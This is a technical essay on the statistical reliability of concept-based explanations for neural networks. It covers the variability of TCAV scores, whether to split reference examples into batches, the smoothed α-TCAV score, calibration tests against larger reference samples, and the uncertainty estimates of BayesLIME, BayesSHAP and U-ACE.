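Variability falls by a factor of 21 with the difference of averages, 7 with logistic regression and 1.6 with hinge loss. Only the first is close to the predicted rate. Wenkmann and Garreau note that some settings converge slowly, as one would expect from a theorem about the limit of large $N$. The constants are also extrapolated from data that end at $N = 300$, so they don't prove that the variability would stop falling. But an analyst with 300 reference examples and the default classifier should not count on the $1/N$ rule.

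The fits also don't test the theory's prediction for the value of $a$, because here $a$ was estimated from the measurements. If a formula gave half the true standard error at every $N$, its estimates would still decline at the correct rate, so checking the rate alone would not reveal the error.

How much the levelling-off matters in practice depends on the model. At the ResNet-50 layer, a variance of 0.0015 means a standard deviation of about 0.04, which few users would mind. At one layer of the BERT classifier, the fit for logistic regression implies a standard deviation of 0.15 at $N = 300$. For the concept "male" at a hidden layer of the income network, with hinge loss, the standard deviation is 0.32, which makes a single run nearly useless for a score between 0 and 1.

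### Inputs with a sensitivity near zero

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the levelling-off largely to what they call borderline points, inputs whose sensitivity is zero or close to it. A TCAV score depends only on the sign of each input's sensitivity. An error in the CAV can change that sign for a borderline point, however small the error becomes. Because all inputs share the same CAV, many signs can change together, in which case the changes don't average out over the class.

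A simple model from Schnoor and colleagues makes it possible to test this account. They treat the sensitivity of one fixed input as a normal variable,

$$S_N \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu, \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the value without estimation noise and $\sigma^2/N$ is the variance that comes from the random CAV. The probability of a positive sign is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

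where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$. The input contributes 1 to the count with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has variance $p(1-p)$.

If $\mu = 0$, then $p = 0.5$ and the variance is 0.25 for every $N$, the largest variance that any quantity between 0 and 1 can have. For any other $\mu$, the variance approaches zero as $N$ grows, though sometimes slowly. If $\mu = 0.02\,\sigma$, for example, the variance falls only from 0.249 at $N = 10$ to 0.232 at $N = 300$, which would look like a plateau to anyone who stopped there. At $N = 10{,}000$ it is 0.022. Schnoor and colleagues describe the verdict on a weak or neutral concept as a coin flip that more data cannot improve, but their formula supports this only for an exactly neutral concept.

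So a sensitivity of exactly zero and one near zero have different consequences, and across a whole class, fewer inputs count as near zero as $N$ grows. Suppose 30% of the inputs have noise-free sensitivities spread evenly between $-0.5\,\sigma$ and $0.5\,\sigma$, and suppose, as the worst case, that the error in the CAV shifts all of them by the same amount. At $N = 100$ a typical shift is $0.1\,\sigma$, which changes the sign of 3% of the class. At $N = 400$ it is $0.05\,\sigma$, which changes the sign of 1.5%. The standard deviation of the TCAV score halves when $N$ quadruples, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. For the variance to plateau permanently, a sizeable group of inputs would need gradients exactly perpendicular to the limiting CAV, which would be a strange coincidence. A long-lasting plateau is easier to explain, because if the part of the network above the layer is almost linear,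 all inputs have nearly the same gradient, and a weak concept makes the whole class change sign at once. The small income network may be an example.

The fitted curves suggest another cause as well. With hinge loss on ResNet-50, the variance of the TCAV score fell by a factor of 1.5 and the variability of the CAV by 1.6. There is no need for borderline inputs to explain why a score stays noisy when the CAV behind it does too. At the hidden layer of the income network where hinge loss left so much noise, the fitted constant for the score nearly vanished with the difference of averages. If the inputs alone were to blame, changing the method should not have made so much difference, since Wenkmann and Garreau found that the various methods converge to similar CAVs. (A small difference in direction could still move some inputs away from zero.)

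Schnoor and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and CAVs computed as differences of averages. They used samples of 40, 160 and 400 examples and redrew the CAV 250 times in each setting. The variance of the class score fell with sample size for every scoring method, including ordinary TCAV, though generally more slowly than $1/N$. Borderline inputs slow the decline, but the evidence does not support the claim that TCAV scores stop improving with more data.

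### One large run or several small ones

Whether the plateau is real matters when an analyst decides how to use a fixed supply of reference examples. The analyst can use them all for one CAV, or divide them into batches, compute a CAV and a TCAV score from each batch, and average the scores.

For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. If the variance of one run does not depend on the number of examples in it, averaging $s$ independent runs divides the variance by $s$. When they split 2,000 random images into varying numbers of batches, the variance of the average fell as the number of batches rose. For a stable CAV, which matters for steering a model or removing a bias, they recommend a single run with as many examples as possible, using the difference of averages to compute the CAV. They cite a measurement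 that this method is about 46 times faster than logistic regression.

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting changes the score itself. Each batch contains only $N/s$ examples, so each CAV is noisier, and for a given input more noise brings the probability of a positive sign closer to one half. In the normal model, the expected value of the averaged score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{s}}\right).$$

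With four batches, the signal in each is half as many standard errors from zero as in the full sample. The table shows the effect on one input. The signal in the first column is $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma$, the number of standard errors by which $\mu$ exceeds zero when one run uses all the examples.

| Full-sample signal | Mean, one run | Variance, one run | Mean, average of four | Variance, average of four |
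|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.133 | 0.691 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.022 | 0.841 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.933 | 0.016 |

At a signal of zero, Wenkmann and Garreau are right: splitting reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.0625 and leaves the mean unchanged. At a signal of two standard errors, splitting lowers the mean from 0.977 to 0.841, which is worse because the noise-free sensitivity is positive. It also raises the variance from 0.022 to 0.033, because each small run is so much noisier that averaging four of them does not compensate. The variances with and without splitting are equal at a signal of about 1.75. If the analyst wants the score to be close to 1 whenever $\mu$ is positive, and judges it by mean squared error, splitting helps only below a signal of about 1.1.

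The shift toward one half can be weaker for a whole class than for a single input, because errors for inputs with positive and negative sensitivities may cancel. Schnoor and colleagues state that their result for one input does not determine the order for every class. The shift will often still be visible, however. For example, if 80% of a class has a signal of +2 and 20% has a signal of −2, the noise-free TCAV score is 0.8, but one large run gives 0.79 on average and four small runs give 0.70.

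This makes the number of examples per run part of the quantity being estimated. For an input with a full-sample signal of 2, the average score is 0.84 with four batches and 0.67 with twenty, using the same model, concept and pool of images. Adding more runs of the smaller size does not bring the average back to the full-sample value of 0.98. Five hundred runs, each a quarter of the original size, would give 0.841 with a standard error of 0.016, so the interval would be narrow but still centred on a value that depends on batch size. A score averaged over runs is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports how many examples went into each run. Schnoor and colleagues propose a smoothed score, α-TCAV, that avoids the choice of batch size. It can match the expected value of the split average using a single CAV, with no larger variance.

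Considering variance alone, the recommendation to split is sound for concepts close to neutral, where repeated runs differ most. It is poor advice for a concept with a clear effect, because one large run is both steadier and closer to the noise-free score. An analyst usually doesn't know in advance which kind of concept she has, but she could find out by roughly estimating the signal from a first run.

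### A method that repeats its mistakes

A program that returned 0.7 for every concept and class, with a standard error of zero, would pass any test of this kind. Its output would stay the same with fresh reference examples, so its stated uncertainty would match the observed spread exactly.

Real methods, such as the t-test against 0.5, can fail in a similar way. Suppose an analyst treats 50 random images as a concept and keeps them in every run, but draws 50 new reference images each time and computes the CAV as a difference of averages. By chance, the average of her 50 images differs a little from the average of all images, and this difference stays the same in all 500 runs. If all inputs in a class have the same gradient, the fixed difference shifts their sensitivity by an amount that, measured in standard errors of a single run, is a draw from a standard normal distribution. With 500 runs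 and a corrected threshold of 0.025, the test rejects 0.5 when the shift exceeds about 0.13 standard errors, which would happen for about 90% of random image sets. The test would then find most of these random CAVs significant, although it is meant to remove them. A better safeguard would be to draw a new random set for the concept role in each run and compare the real concept's scores with the scores from these random sets.

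More examples of the concept would not necessarily help either. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a larger concept set can reduce sampling variability but still represent the intended concept poorly. The "CEO" concept, with its pinstripes, is an example.

They rank the methods by stability but do not determine which performs best on later tasks, because "such comparisons are difficult without available ground-truth". They find that CAVs from different methods are very similar, which is some reassurance that the choice of classifier is not producing the result. But this is weak evidence that the result is right, since every method was trained on the same examples. If the executives in the photographs wear suits, the CAVs from logistic regression, hinge loss and the difference of averages will all reflect the suits.

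## Calibration against a more precise estimate

Repeated runs show how much a result varies, but they provide no outcome for checking a stated probability. A more precise estimate can provide one. The analyst computes an explanation from a small sample, for example 40 photographs of birds with and without a red breast. She then computes the same quantity from several thousand photographs she had set aside, and treats this result as the outcome. If she used small samples to assign a probability of 0.8 to a positive sensitivity in each of 500 cases, the sensitivity computed from the large sample should be positive in about 400 of them.

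The program that returns 0.7 for everything would probably fail this test, because the outcomes are now the signs of sensitivity scores computed from the model's activations, and 70% of them would be positive only by luck.

The sample used to compute the interval must not overlap with the sample used to compute the reference value. Suppose a well-calibrated 95% interval comes from 40 examples and the reference value from 160. If the samples are separate, the interval contains the reference value in only 92% of cases, because the reference value has its own error. If the 160 examples include the 40, the two estimates share part of their error and the figure rises to 97.6%. With a reference sample of many thousands of examples, both figures approach 95%.

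### Coverage tests for feature importance

Slack and colleagues used this design in 2020 for the importance of single input features, when they checked 95% intervals from 100 perturbations against values from 10,000. Their intervals come from a Bayesian version of LIME's linear fit. For a perturbation $z$ and feature weights $\phi$, they model the classifier's output as

$$y = \phi^\top z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi(z)}\right),$$

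where $\pi(z)$ is larger for perturbations closer to the original input. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability distribution for each weight, and the middle 95% of it is the interval.

The classifier is deterministic, so $\epsilon$ is the part of its output that a linear fit misses rather than noise. The method treats $\epsilon$ as random, so the intervals may not have the right width. This approximation seems to do little harm for BayesLIME. The BayesSHAP intervals contained the reference in 98.4% of cases for images of the digit 1, but in only 87.9% for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. (The paper's text gives 89.2% as the lowest figure, which doesn't match its table.) Slack and colleagues call both methods well calibrated, which is generous given that the BayesSHAP intervals for COMPAS miss the reference 12% of the time when they should miss it 5% of the time.

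The reference's error is too small to explain that shortfall. With 100 times as many perturbations, its standard error is about a tenth of the interval's, which lowers the measured coverage of a correctly calibrated 95% interval only to 94.9%. The problem is larger when the two samples are closer in size. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026), which builds intervals for feature importance in an ensemble of small models, tests 90% intervals from 200 to 2,000 observations against a target computed from 10,000. It warns that this makes the measured coverage slightly too low, especially for large samples. If every observation contributes the same variance, a correctly calibrated 90% interval would have a measured coverage of 89.7% at 200 observations and 86.7% at 2,000. After adjusting for this, *LOCO-AdaMP* reports the nominal coverage in almost all settings.

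An average over many inputs can also hide errors. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), a study of fast approximations to calculations in particle physics, describes intervals that are too wide where the function is easy to fit and too narrow where it is hard, so the errors cancel in the average. The ImageNet figures from Slack and colleagues average over 100 pictures per class, with 20 image regions each. An average of 95% could come from 99% on half the pictures and 91% on the rest.

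BayesLIME's coverage depends on the prior. With the default prior, which carries almost no weight, coverage for images of the digit 4 was about 96%. A prior with as much weight as 100 perturbations lowered coverage to 72.2% when it assumed almost no misfit, and raised it to 100% when it assumed a large misfit. Intervals that always contain the reference are also badly calibrated, because they are far wider than they need to be.

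In another experiment, they explained a function they had written themselves from four linear pieces, so they knew the true weights. They plotted interval width against distance from the true weights and found that narrower intervals went with smaller distances. This is a weaker result than coverage, because intervals a tenth of the right width would produce the same pattern.

More recent work on feature importance derives coverage mathematically. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proves that, under four assumptions, its intervals reach their nominal coverage as the sample grows. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives intervals for averages of powers of the absolute SHAP values. Its theory assumes that the estimate of the true relation between inputs and outcomes in the population becomes increasingly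 accurate. Its intervals therefore measure importance in that relation, not in the behaviour of one trained classifier, which may have learned the relation badly.

### From a sign to a probability

A TCAV score gives no interval and no probability for a single input, only a vote of 1 if the sensitivity is positive and 0 if it is not. Schnoor and colleagues replace this vote with a smooth one,

$$\Phi(\alpha S),$$

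where $S$ is the sensitivity score, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve from the previous section and $\alpha$ sets how steep the vote is. For very large $\alpha$ the vote is again 0 or 1, as in ordinary TCAV. For $\alpha$ near zero every input gets one half. They call the resulting score α-TCAV.

One choice of $\alpha$ turns the vote into a probability. As before, the sensitivity $S_N$ from $N$ examples is normal around a noise-free value $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. Now suppose that before seeing any data, the analyst considers every value of $\mu$ equally plausible, which statisticians call a flat prior. By Bayes' theorem, each value of $\mu$ is then as plausible, after observing $S_N$, as the observation would be probable if that value were correct. This probability depends only on the distance between $S_N$ and $\mu$, so the result is a normal distribution for $\mu$, centred on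 $S_N$ with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The share of it that lies above zero is

$$P(\mu > 0 \mid S_N) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,S_N}{\sigma}\right),$$

so $\Phi(\alpha S_N)$ equals the probability of a positive sensitivity if $\alpha = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$.

If an input's estimated sensitivity is 0.4 standard errors above zero, the probability that its true sensitivity is positive is $\Phi(0.4) = 0.655$. If the large-sample reference is positive, the squared error is $(1 - 0.655)^2 = 0.119$. The table compares this vote with three others on the same input. The last column gives the average squared error if 0.655 is the correct probability.

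| Vote | Value | Squared error, positive reference | Squared error, negative reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.345 |
| α-TCAV, probability | 0.655 | 0.119 | 0.430 | 0.226 |
| α-TCAV, matched to five batches | 0.579 | 0.177 | 0.336 | 0.232 |
| Always one half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The hard vote does worse on average than giving no answer. The vote matched to five batches uses a smaller $\alpha$, equal to $\sqrt{N}/\sigma$ divided by $\sqrt{s-1}$ for $s$ batches, which here halves it. This version has the same expected value as the split average, the subject of the dispute over splitting. For a neutral concept, its variance is about a third lower than the split average's, because it equals the average result over all the batches that could have produced the same full-sample CAV. This removes the random variation from how the examples were assigned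 to batches.

A class contains many inputs, and they do not share one $\sigma$. An error in the CAV affects each input through that input's gradient. If $z_i$ is the gradient for input $i$ and $\Sigma$ now stands for the covariance of the CAV itself, the variance of the sensitivity $S_i$ and the standardised sensitivity are

$$\tau_i^2 = z_i^\top \Sigma\, z_i, \qquad t_i = \frac{S_i}{\tau_i},$$

and the class score is the average of $\Phi(\kappa t_i)$ over the class. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives probabilities, and $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ matches $s$ batches. The analyst estimates $\Sigma$ only once, from the activations of the concept and reference examples.

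In the toy layer with two units, the first zebra photograph had a sensitivity of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so $t$ is 1.21 and the probability of a positive sensitivity is 0.89. The second had a sensitivity of −0.2. Its gradient (1, −1) gives a variance of 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, so $t$ is −0.89 and the probability is 0.19. Ordinary TCAV would count the two photographs as 1 and 0. If the first gradient were twice as long, the sensitivity and its standard deviation would both double, so the probability would stay at 0.89. The smooth vote depends on how clear the sign is and does not measure how strongly stripes affect the output.

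The spread of sensitivities across the class is not a valid substitute for $\tau_i$, because sensitivity to stripes varies between zebra photographs and would still vary if the CAV had no error. An input with a gradient of zero has no standardised sensitivity, and Schnoor and colleagues assign it a value of one half. This also removes an oddity of ordinary TCAV, which counts a concept with no effect as a negative one.

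### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested these probabilities in the bird experiment from the previous section, which uses CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs labelled by species and visible attributes. They trained a nonlinear classifier to recognise species from the fixed features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The classifier had to be nonlinear because with a linear one, every photograph in a class would have the same gradient and the same vote.

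They used separate photographs to train the classifier, compute the small-sample CAVs, compute the reference CAV and evaluate the scores. They chose the ten attributes by how many examples supported them, before looking at any TCAV results. The ten attributes, ten species, three sample sizes and three random seeds gave 900 settings. In each setting, they applied every scoring method to the same 250 redraws of the CAV. The split version used five batches, so at the smallest sample size, 40, each of its CAVs came from only eight photographs.

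The redraws are essential because photographs that share a CAV can have the wrong sign together. Testing the method with a single small sample and 100 evaluation photographs would be much closer to running one trial than 100. The three seeds add less, since they changed the classifier on top but not the features in which the CAVs are defined.

The outcome for each photograph is the sign of its sensitivity under the reference CAV. Each method's score is its Brier score over photographs, averaged over redraws, attribute-species pairs and seeds. When the reference CAV was built from all the available reference photographs, α-TCAV with $\kappa = 1$ had the best Brier score overall, as the theory predicts. Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable method. The paper shows the Brier scores only as curves, so the size of the advantage is harder to judge than its direction.

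Smoothing hardly changed the order of the concepts. The rank correlation between α-TCAV with $\kappa = 1$ and ordinary TCAV was close to 1, as was the one between the matched version and the split average. Someone who only wants to know which attributes rank highest for a species would gain little from the smooth vote.

### Two references for one attribute

The result changed with a different reference. The *pooled reference* is the average activation of all reference photographs that show the attribute minus the average activation of those that do not. Attributes are unevenly distributed over species, so this direction partly represents species. Schnoor and colleagues therefore also computed a *species-balanced reference* by taking the same difference within each species and averaging over species with equal weight.

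An invented example shows how far the pooled and balanced directions can differ. One unit of a layer is 1 if the bird has a red breast, and another is 1 if the bird is large; otherwise, each is 0. There are 100 photographs of a large species, 90 with a red breast, and 100 of a small species, 10 with a red breast. Of the red-breasted birds, 90% are large, compared with 10% of the others, so the pooled direction is (1, 0.8). Size doesn't vary within each species, so the balanced direction is (1, 0). For a photograph with the gradient (0.5, −1), the sensitivity is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 under the pooled direction and +0.5 under the balanced one, so the photograph has opposite outcomes in the two tests.

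A small sample drawn from all the photographs gives an estimate of the pooled direction, and more data brings that estimate closer to −0.3. If the standard error is 0.6 with 40 examples, the average probability of a positive sensitivity and its average squared error against each reference are as follows.

| Examples | Standard error | Average probability | Squared error, pooled sign | Squared error, balanced sign |
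|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 160 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

The method works as intended in every row, but more examples reduce its uncertainty around an answer that is wrong by the balanced reference. In the real data, Schnoor and colleagues found that the mean squared error of the class score rose modestly with more examples for some of the smoothed methods. They attribute this to the systematic gap between the two directions, which becomes more visible as the sampling noise shrinks. It also makes sense that only smoothed methods were affected. With few examples, their scores are near one half, which limits their error, but the scores move away from one half as the sample grows. Ordinary TCAV starts with so much variance that the reduction in noise can outweigh the effect of the gap.

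Against the balanced reference, the version matched to five batches was generally more robust than the one with $\kappa = 1$. The normal model explains why. Suppose the balanced sensitivity of an input differs from the pooled one by a random amount with a standard deviation of $d$ standard errors. The correct probability that the balanced sensitivity is positive is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{1 + d^2}}\right),$$

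so $\kappa$ should be $1/\sqrt{1+d^2}$ instead of 1. With five batches $\kappa$ is 0.5, which is correct if $d$ is about 1.7. But this 0.5 comes from the number of batches and has nothing to do with birds. If $d$ were 1.7 at 40 examples, it would be 5.5 at 400, because the standard error shrinks and the gap does not. The right $\kappa$ would then be 0.18. The matched version did better because it hedges more, and an analyst can't rely on it to hedge by the right amount.

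Which score is best calibrated therefore depends on the choice of reference. Schnoor and colleagues also make this point, and they found that the share of photographs with a positive sign often differed considerably between the two references. The balanced reference makes more sense for a user who wants to know about red breasts rather than species, but it is not the truth either. Males are more colourful in many species, so a difference within a species can still reflect other features of male plumage.

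Success against the pooled reference shows less than the word "calibrated" suggests. The reference has the same target as the small samples, so comparing them cannot reveal that the target is wrong. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) uses the term "bias-eliminated coverage" for a similar measure, the share of intervals that contain the average of the method's own estimates, and notes that this is not the probability of containing the true target. The paper still requires the check, because an interval that misses even its own average is certainly too narrow or in the wrong place. Checking against the pooled reference is useful for the same reason.

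### The inputs left out

The reference sign is itself uncertain when an input's sensitivity is close to zero. Schnoor and colleagues therefore compute the Brier score only on inputs whose sign is resolved, meaning that the reference sensitivity is more than 2.576 reference standard errors from zero (99% confidence). This avoids scoring a method against a reference sign that could easily be wrong, but it also removes the near-neutral inputs, which were the reason for replacing the hard vote.

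Excluding inputs whose sign the reference cannot resolve shrinks the test and also biases it. Suppose the reference uses ten times as many examples as the small sample. An input then counts only if its reference sensitivity is at least 0.81 small-sample standard errors from zero. Consider all inputs that the small sample places 0.4 standard errors above zero, which gives each a 0.655 probability of having a positive sign. Under the flat prior, about 53% of them would be unresolved. Of the rest, 74% would have a positive sign, because a reference value above +0.81 is much more likely than one below −0.81. The probability of 0.655, which was correct for all the inputs together, would therefore look too cautious.

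This favours methods that give extreme answers. On the remaining inputs, the average squared error of the hard vote falls from about 0.345 to 0.26, while that of the correct probability falls only from 0.226 to 0.20. The smooth vote still does better in this example, so the filter probably did not create its advantage over ordinary TCAV. But the filter helps $\kappa = 1$, which could affect a close comparison with $\kappa = 0.5$.

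An analyst can avoid the problem by testing the value of the sensitivity instead of its sign. If $\tau$ is the standard error from the small sample and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference, then under the normal model

$$S \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tau^2 + \tau_{\text{ref}}^2}$$

should contain the reference sensitivity in 95% of cases. This includes the inputs near zero, and it allows for the error in the reference. It tests the same normal distribution from which α-TCAV computes its probabilities. At the very least, a report of Brier scores on resolved inputs should state how many inputs the rule removed.

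### What a flat prior assumes

For a single input, "the sensitivity is positive" is either true or false, however many samples the analyst draws. A probability of 0.655 can therefore be calibrated only over a collection of inputs and concepts, and whether it is calibrated depends on what the collection contains. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) likewise defines expected coverage as an average taken jointly over the unknown quantity and the data. A method can have the right average coverage and still be overconfident in part of the range.

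With a flat prior, the average runs over a collection in which very large sensitivities are as common as small ones. No real collection is like that. Suppose instead that the noise-free sensitivities are normal around zero, with a standard deviation of $\omega$ standard errors of the small sample. The correct probability is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2}}\; t\right).$$

For an input at $t = 2$, α-TCAV with $\kappa = 1$ gives 0.977. The correct value is 0.971 if $\omega$ is 3, 0.921 if $\omega$ is 1, and 0.814 if $\omega$ is 0.5. The flat prior does little harm when most concepts have clear effects, but it produces overconfidence when most effects are small compared with the noise, as happens when an analyst supplies a long set of mostly irrelevant concepts.

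More data helps because $\omega$ grows as the standard error shrinks. If $\omega$ is 0.5 with 40 examples, it is 1.6 with 400, and the correct probability at $t = 2$ rises to 0.95. The version matched to five batches is also a correct probability for one particular prior, with $\omega$ about 0.58. Neither version is calibrated "by construction" for a new concept set, although Schnoor and colleagues use that phrase for $\kappa = 1$. Their experiment supports the claim for ten well-supported bird attributes. Extending the test to attributes unrelated to the species in question would be easy and would reveal more about everyday use.

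The normal approximation is less of a worry than the covariance estimate. Wenkmann and Garreau proved only that the approximation holds for large $N$, but for a difference of averages it is often good with a few dozen examples. The covariance matrix of a 512-unit layer of ResNet-18 has more than 130,000 distinct entries, which 40 photographs cannot determine. The analyst needs only the variance along each gradient, which is much easier to estimate, but an error in it changes $t_i$ directly.

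### Other recent work on concepts

Tests of this kind appear rare for concept-based explanations. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audits such explanations with five measures: attribution accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, stability and consistency. Consistency is the variance of the importance score over repeated runs, and lower is better. None of the five compares a stated uncertainty with an outcome.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) controls a different kind of error. Its method, CUTTIE, searches for groups of units in a network that carry information about the outcome that the rest of the layer does not. The paper applies it to a model that predicts the activity of DNA sequences in zebrafish embryos. CUTTIE arranges the units in a tree of nested clusters and tests from the top down, testing smaller clusters only if the larger one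 containing them passed. Smaller clusters have stricter significance thresholds. In a layer of 200 units with an overall error rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.005 for a cluster of 20 units, and 0.00025 for a single unit. This keeps the probability of even one false finding in the layer below 5%, provided that the individual tests are valid.

The paper criticises TCAV and similar methods for reporting scores "with no statement of statistical confidence", but this overlooks the t-test that Kim and colleagues included from the start. The paper is right that a single t-test doesn't protect against false findings when an analyst searches through many candidates. However, CUTTIE's guarantee covers only false findings and gives no range for the size of an effect. A procedure can keep its false findings below 5% and still produce intervals that miss the value they are meant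 to contain, as *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* also notes.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimates how much concepts in a question affect a language model's answers. It fits one Bayesian model to a whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size, and reports a 90% credible interval for each effect. To check these intervals, an analyst could ask the language model each question many more times, compute each effect from those answers alone, and count how often the original interval contains it. This check would be especially useful for concepts whose effects are much larger than those of similar concepts, because the assumption pulls their estimates toward the others and could make their intervals miss the true effects.

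## Tests on models built to behave in a known way

To detect that a method estimates the wrong quantity, an analyst needs a model whose behaviour she knows from another source, because collecting more data with the same method won't expose the error. She usually gets such a model by controlling its training data. For example, she can paste the letter U on every picture of a car, train a classifier on the pictures, and expect the letter to matter for the class "car".

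Researchers may be able to infer from the training data that a concept has no effect, that two concepts matter equally, or that an effect is positive, but they can almost never infer an exact importance score, such as 0.62. They can still use this partial knowledge to test an uncertainty estimate. The interval for a concept with no effect should contain zero, and the interval for a concept that never occurs in the probe dataset should be wide.

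Piratla and colleagues ran several such tests on U-ACE, their method, which accounts for an error range in each concept activation when fitting a linear model. Judging the results requires knowing how U-ACE computes its uncertainty.

### From two angles to a posterior

CLIP turns a concept's text description, such as "wings", into a vector $t_k$ and an image $x$ into a vector $g(x)$. The cosine of the angle $\theta_k$ between them measures how well the image matches the description. But the explained model may not represent wings at all, so a second angle, $\alpha_k$, measures how well its layer can reproduce CLIP's scores. The analyst lists the CLIP scores of all $N$ probe images and searches for the direction $v$ in the layer that gives the most similar list:

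$$\cos\alpha_k = \max_v\ \text{cos-sim}\Big(\big[t_k\cdot g(x_i)\big]_{i=1}^{N},\ \big[v\cdot f_l(x_i)\big]_{i=1}^{N}\Big).$$

In the explained model, the angle between image and concept can then differ from $\theta_k$ by up to $\alpha_k$. Since $\cos(\theta \pm \alpha) = \cos\theta\cos\alpha \mp \sin\theta\sin\alpha$, the concept activation has the mean and error

$$m_k(x) = \cos\theta_k\cos\alpha_k, \qquad s_k(x) = \sin\theta_k\sin\alpha_k .$$

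If $\cos\theta_k = 0.3$ and $\cos\alpha_k = 0.8$, the sines are 0.954 and 0.6. The mean is then 0.24 and the error 0.57, so the activation lies between −0.33 and 0.81.

That range is an outer bound, not a standard error. The activation reaches the ends of the range only if the mismatch between the two models points exactly toward or away from the image. If the mismatch pointed in a random direction in 512 dimensions, the activation would typically deviate from its mean by only about 0.025. The proof of the bound also assumes that the two models' representations differ only by a rotation and that the probe images are spread evenly over all directions.

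Another weakness is that the formula for $\alpha_k$, as written, does not subtract the average from either list. If CLIP's scores for a concept average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a list that contains 0.2 for every image has a cosine of 0.995 with those scores. A layer could therefore seem to encode a concept without distinguishing the images that show it from those that don't.

The second stage fits the logits of one class to the activation means. Piratla and colleagues want weights whose predictions barely change when the activations shift within their error ranges, so each weight should be small if its concept has a large error. With $\epsilon_k$ as the average of $s_k(x)$ over the probe dataset, they express this as a prior:

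$$w_k \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\lambda}{\epsilon_k^2}\right).$$

Let $C$ be the matrix of activation means, with a row for each concept and a column for each probe image, and let $Y$ be the list of logits. The posterior, which combines the prior with these data, is a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$ and mean $\mu$:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \beta\, C C^\top + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{diag}(\epsilon_1^2, \dots, \epsilon_K^2), \qquad \mu = \beta\,\Sigma\, C\, Y .$$

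The number $\beta$ sets how closely the fit follows the logits. Piratla and colleagues choose both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ by maximum likelihood. The logits contain no noise, so $\beta$ could be very large, but tuning it gave them better explanations. The width of the posterior depends on $\beta$. Where the data outweigh the prior, quadrupling $\beta$ halves the posterior standard deviation.

For comparisons with other methods, U-ACE scores a concept's importance as the posterior mean of its weight divided by the posterior standard deviation, $\mu_k/\sqrt{\Sigma_{kk}}$. This score measures how clearly the weight differs from zero, not how large it is. A weight of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2 scores 3, and so does a weight of 6 with a standard deviation of 2.

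### Unimportant and unknown concepts

In U-ACE, the prior standard deviation is $\sqrt{\lambda}/\epsilon_k$, so doubling a concept's error halves the prior's width and pulls the concept's weight more strongly toward zero. Errors in measuring an input normally make its weight less certain. They have the opposite effect here because the prior is designed to keep predictions stable, not to represent evidence about the weight.

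The effect is easiest to see for a concept whose activations do not overlap with those of other concepts. Its posterior variance is then

$$\Sigma_{kk} = \frac{1}{\beta\sum_i m_k(x_i)^2 + \epsilon_k^2/\lambda} .$$

The table uses invented values and $\lambda = 0.01$. All three concepts have a posterior mean of zero.

| Concept | Data term $\beta\sum m^2$ | Average error $\epsilon$ | Posterior standard deviation |
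|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and present in the probe images, but unused | 25 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Encoded, but missing from the probe images | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Poorly encoded and missing from the probe images | 0 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

The analyst has good evidence that the unused concept is unimportant. She has no evidence about the poorly encoded concept, yet its interval is the narrowest. She can use the posterior to distinguish an unimportant concept from one whose importance is unknown only if the layer encodes the concept well. Even then, she can't use the importance score to do this, because the score is zero whenever the mean is zero, whatever the standard deviation.

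A poorly encoded concept can also get an interval that excludes its true weight. Suppose that weight is 2, the data term is 16 and the average error is 0.52. The prior adds $0.52^2/0.01 \approx 27$ to the data term, which shrinks the posterior mean to $2 \times 16/43 = 0.74$. The standard deviation is 0.15, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.04. A larger $\lambda$ would reduce the shrinkage, but all concepts share one $\lambda$.

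### Missing colours

Piratla and colleagues trained a small network on noisy images, each of a single colour. Red and green images belonged to one class, blue and white images to the other, and all four colours were equally common, so they expected red and green to matter equally. The concept set contained the four colour names. When the probe dataset had the same mix of colours, U-ACE and the other methods gave red and green positive importance for their class, and blue and white zero or negative importance. They then changed the mix in the probe dataset without changing the network.

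When the probe dataset had no red images, most methods gave red an incorrect importance, and a user would have concluded that green matters more than red. With no green images, the error reversed. U-ACE reported a large uncertainty for the missing colour, and its difference between red and green was not statistically significant at either extreme.

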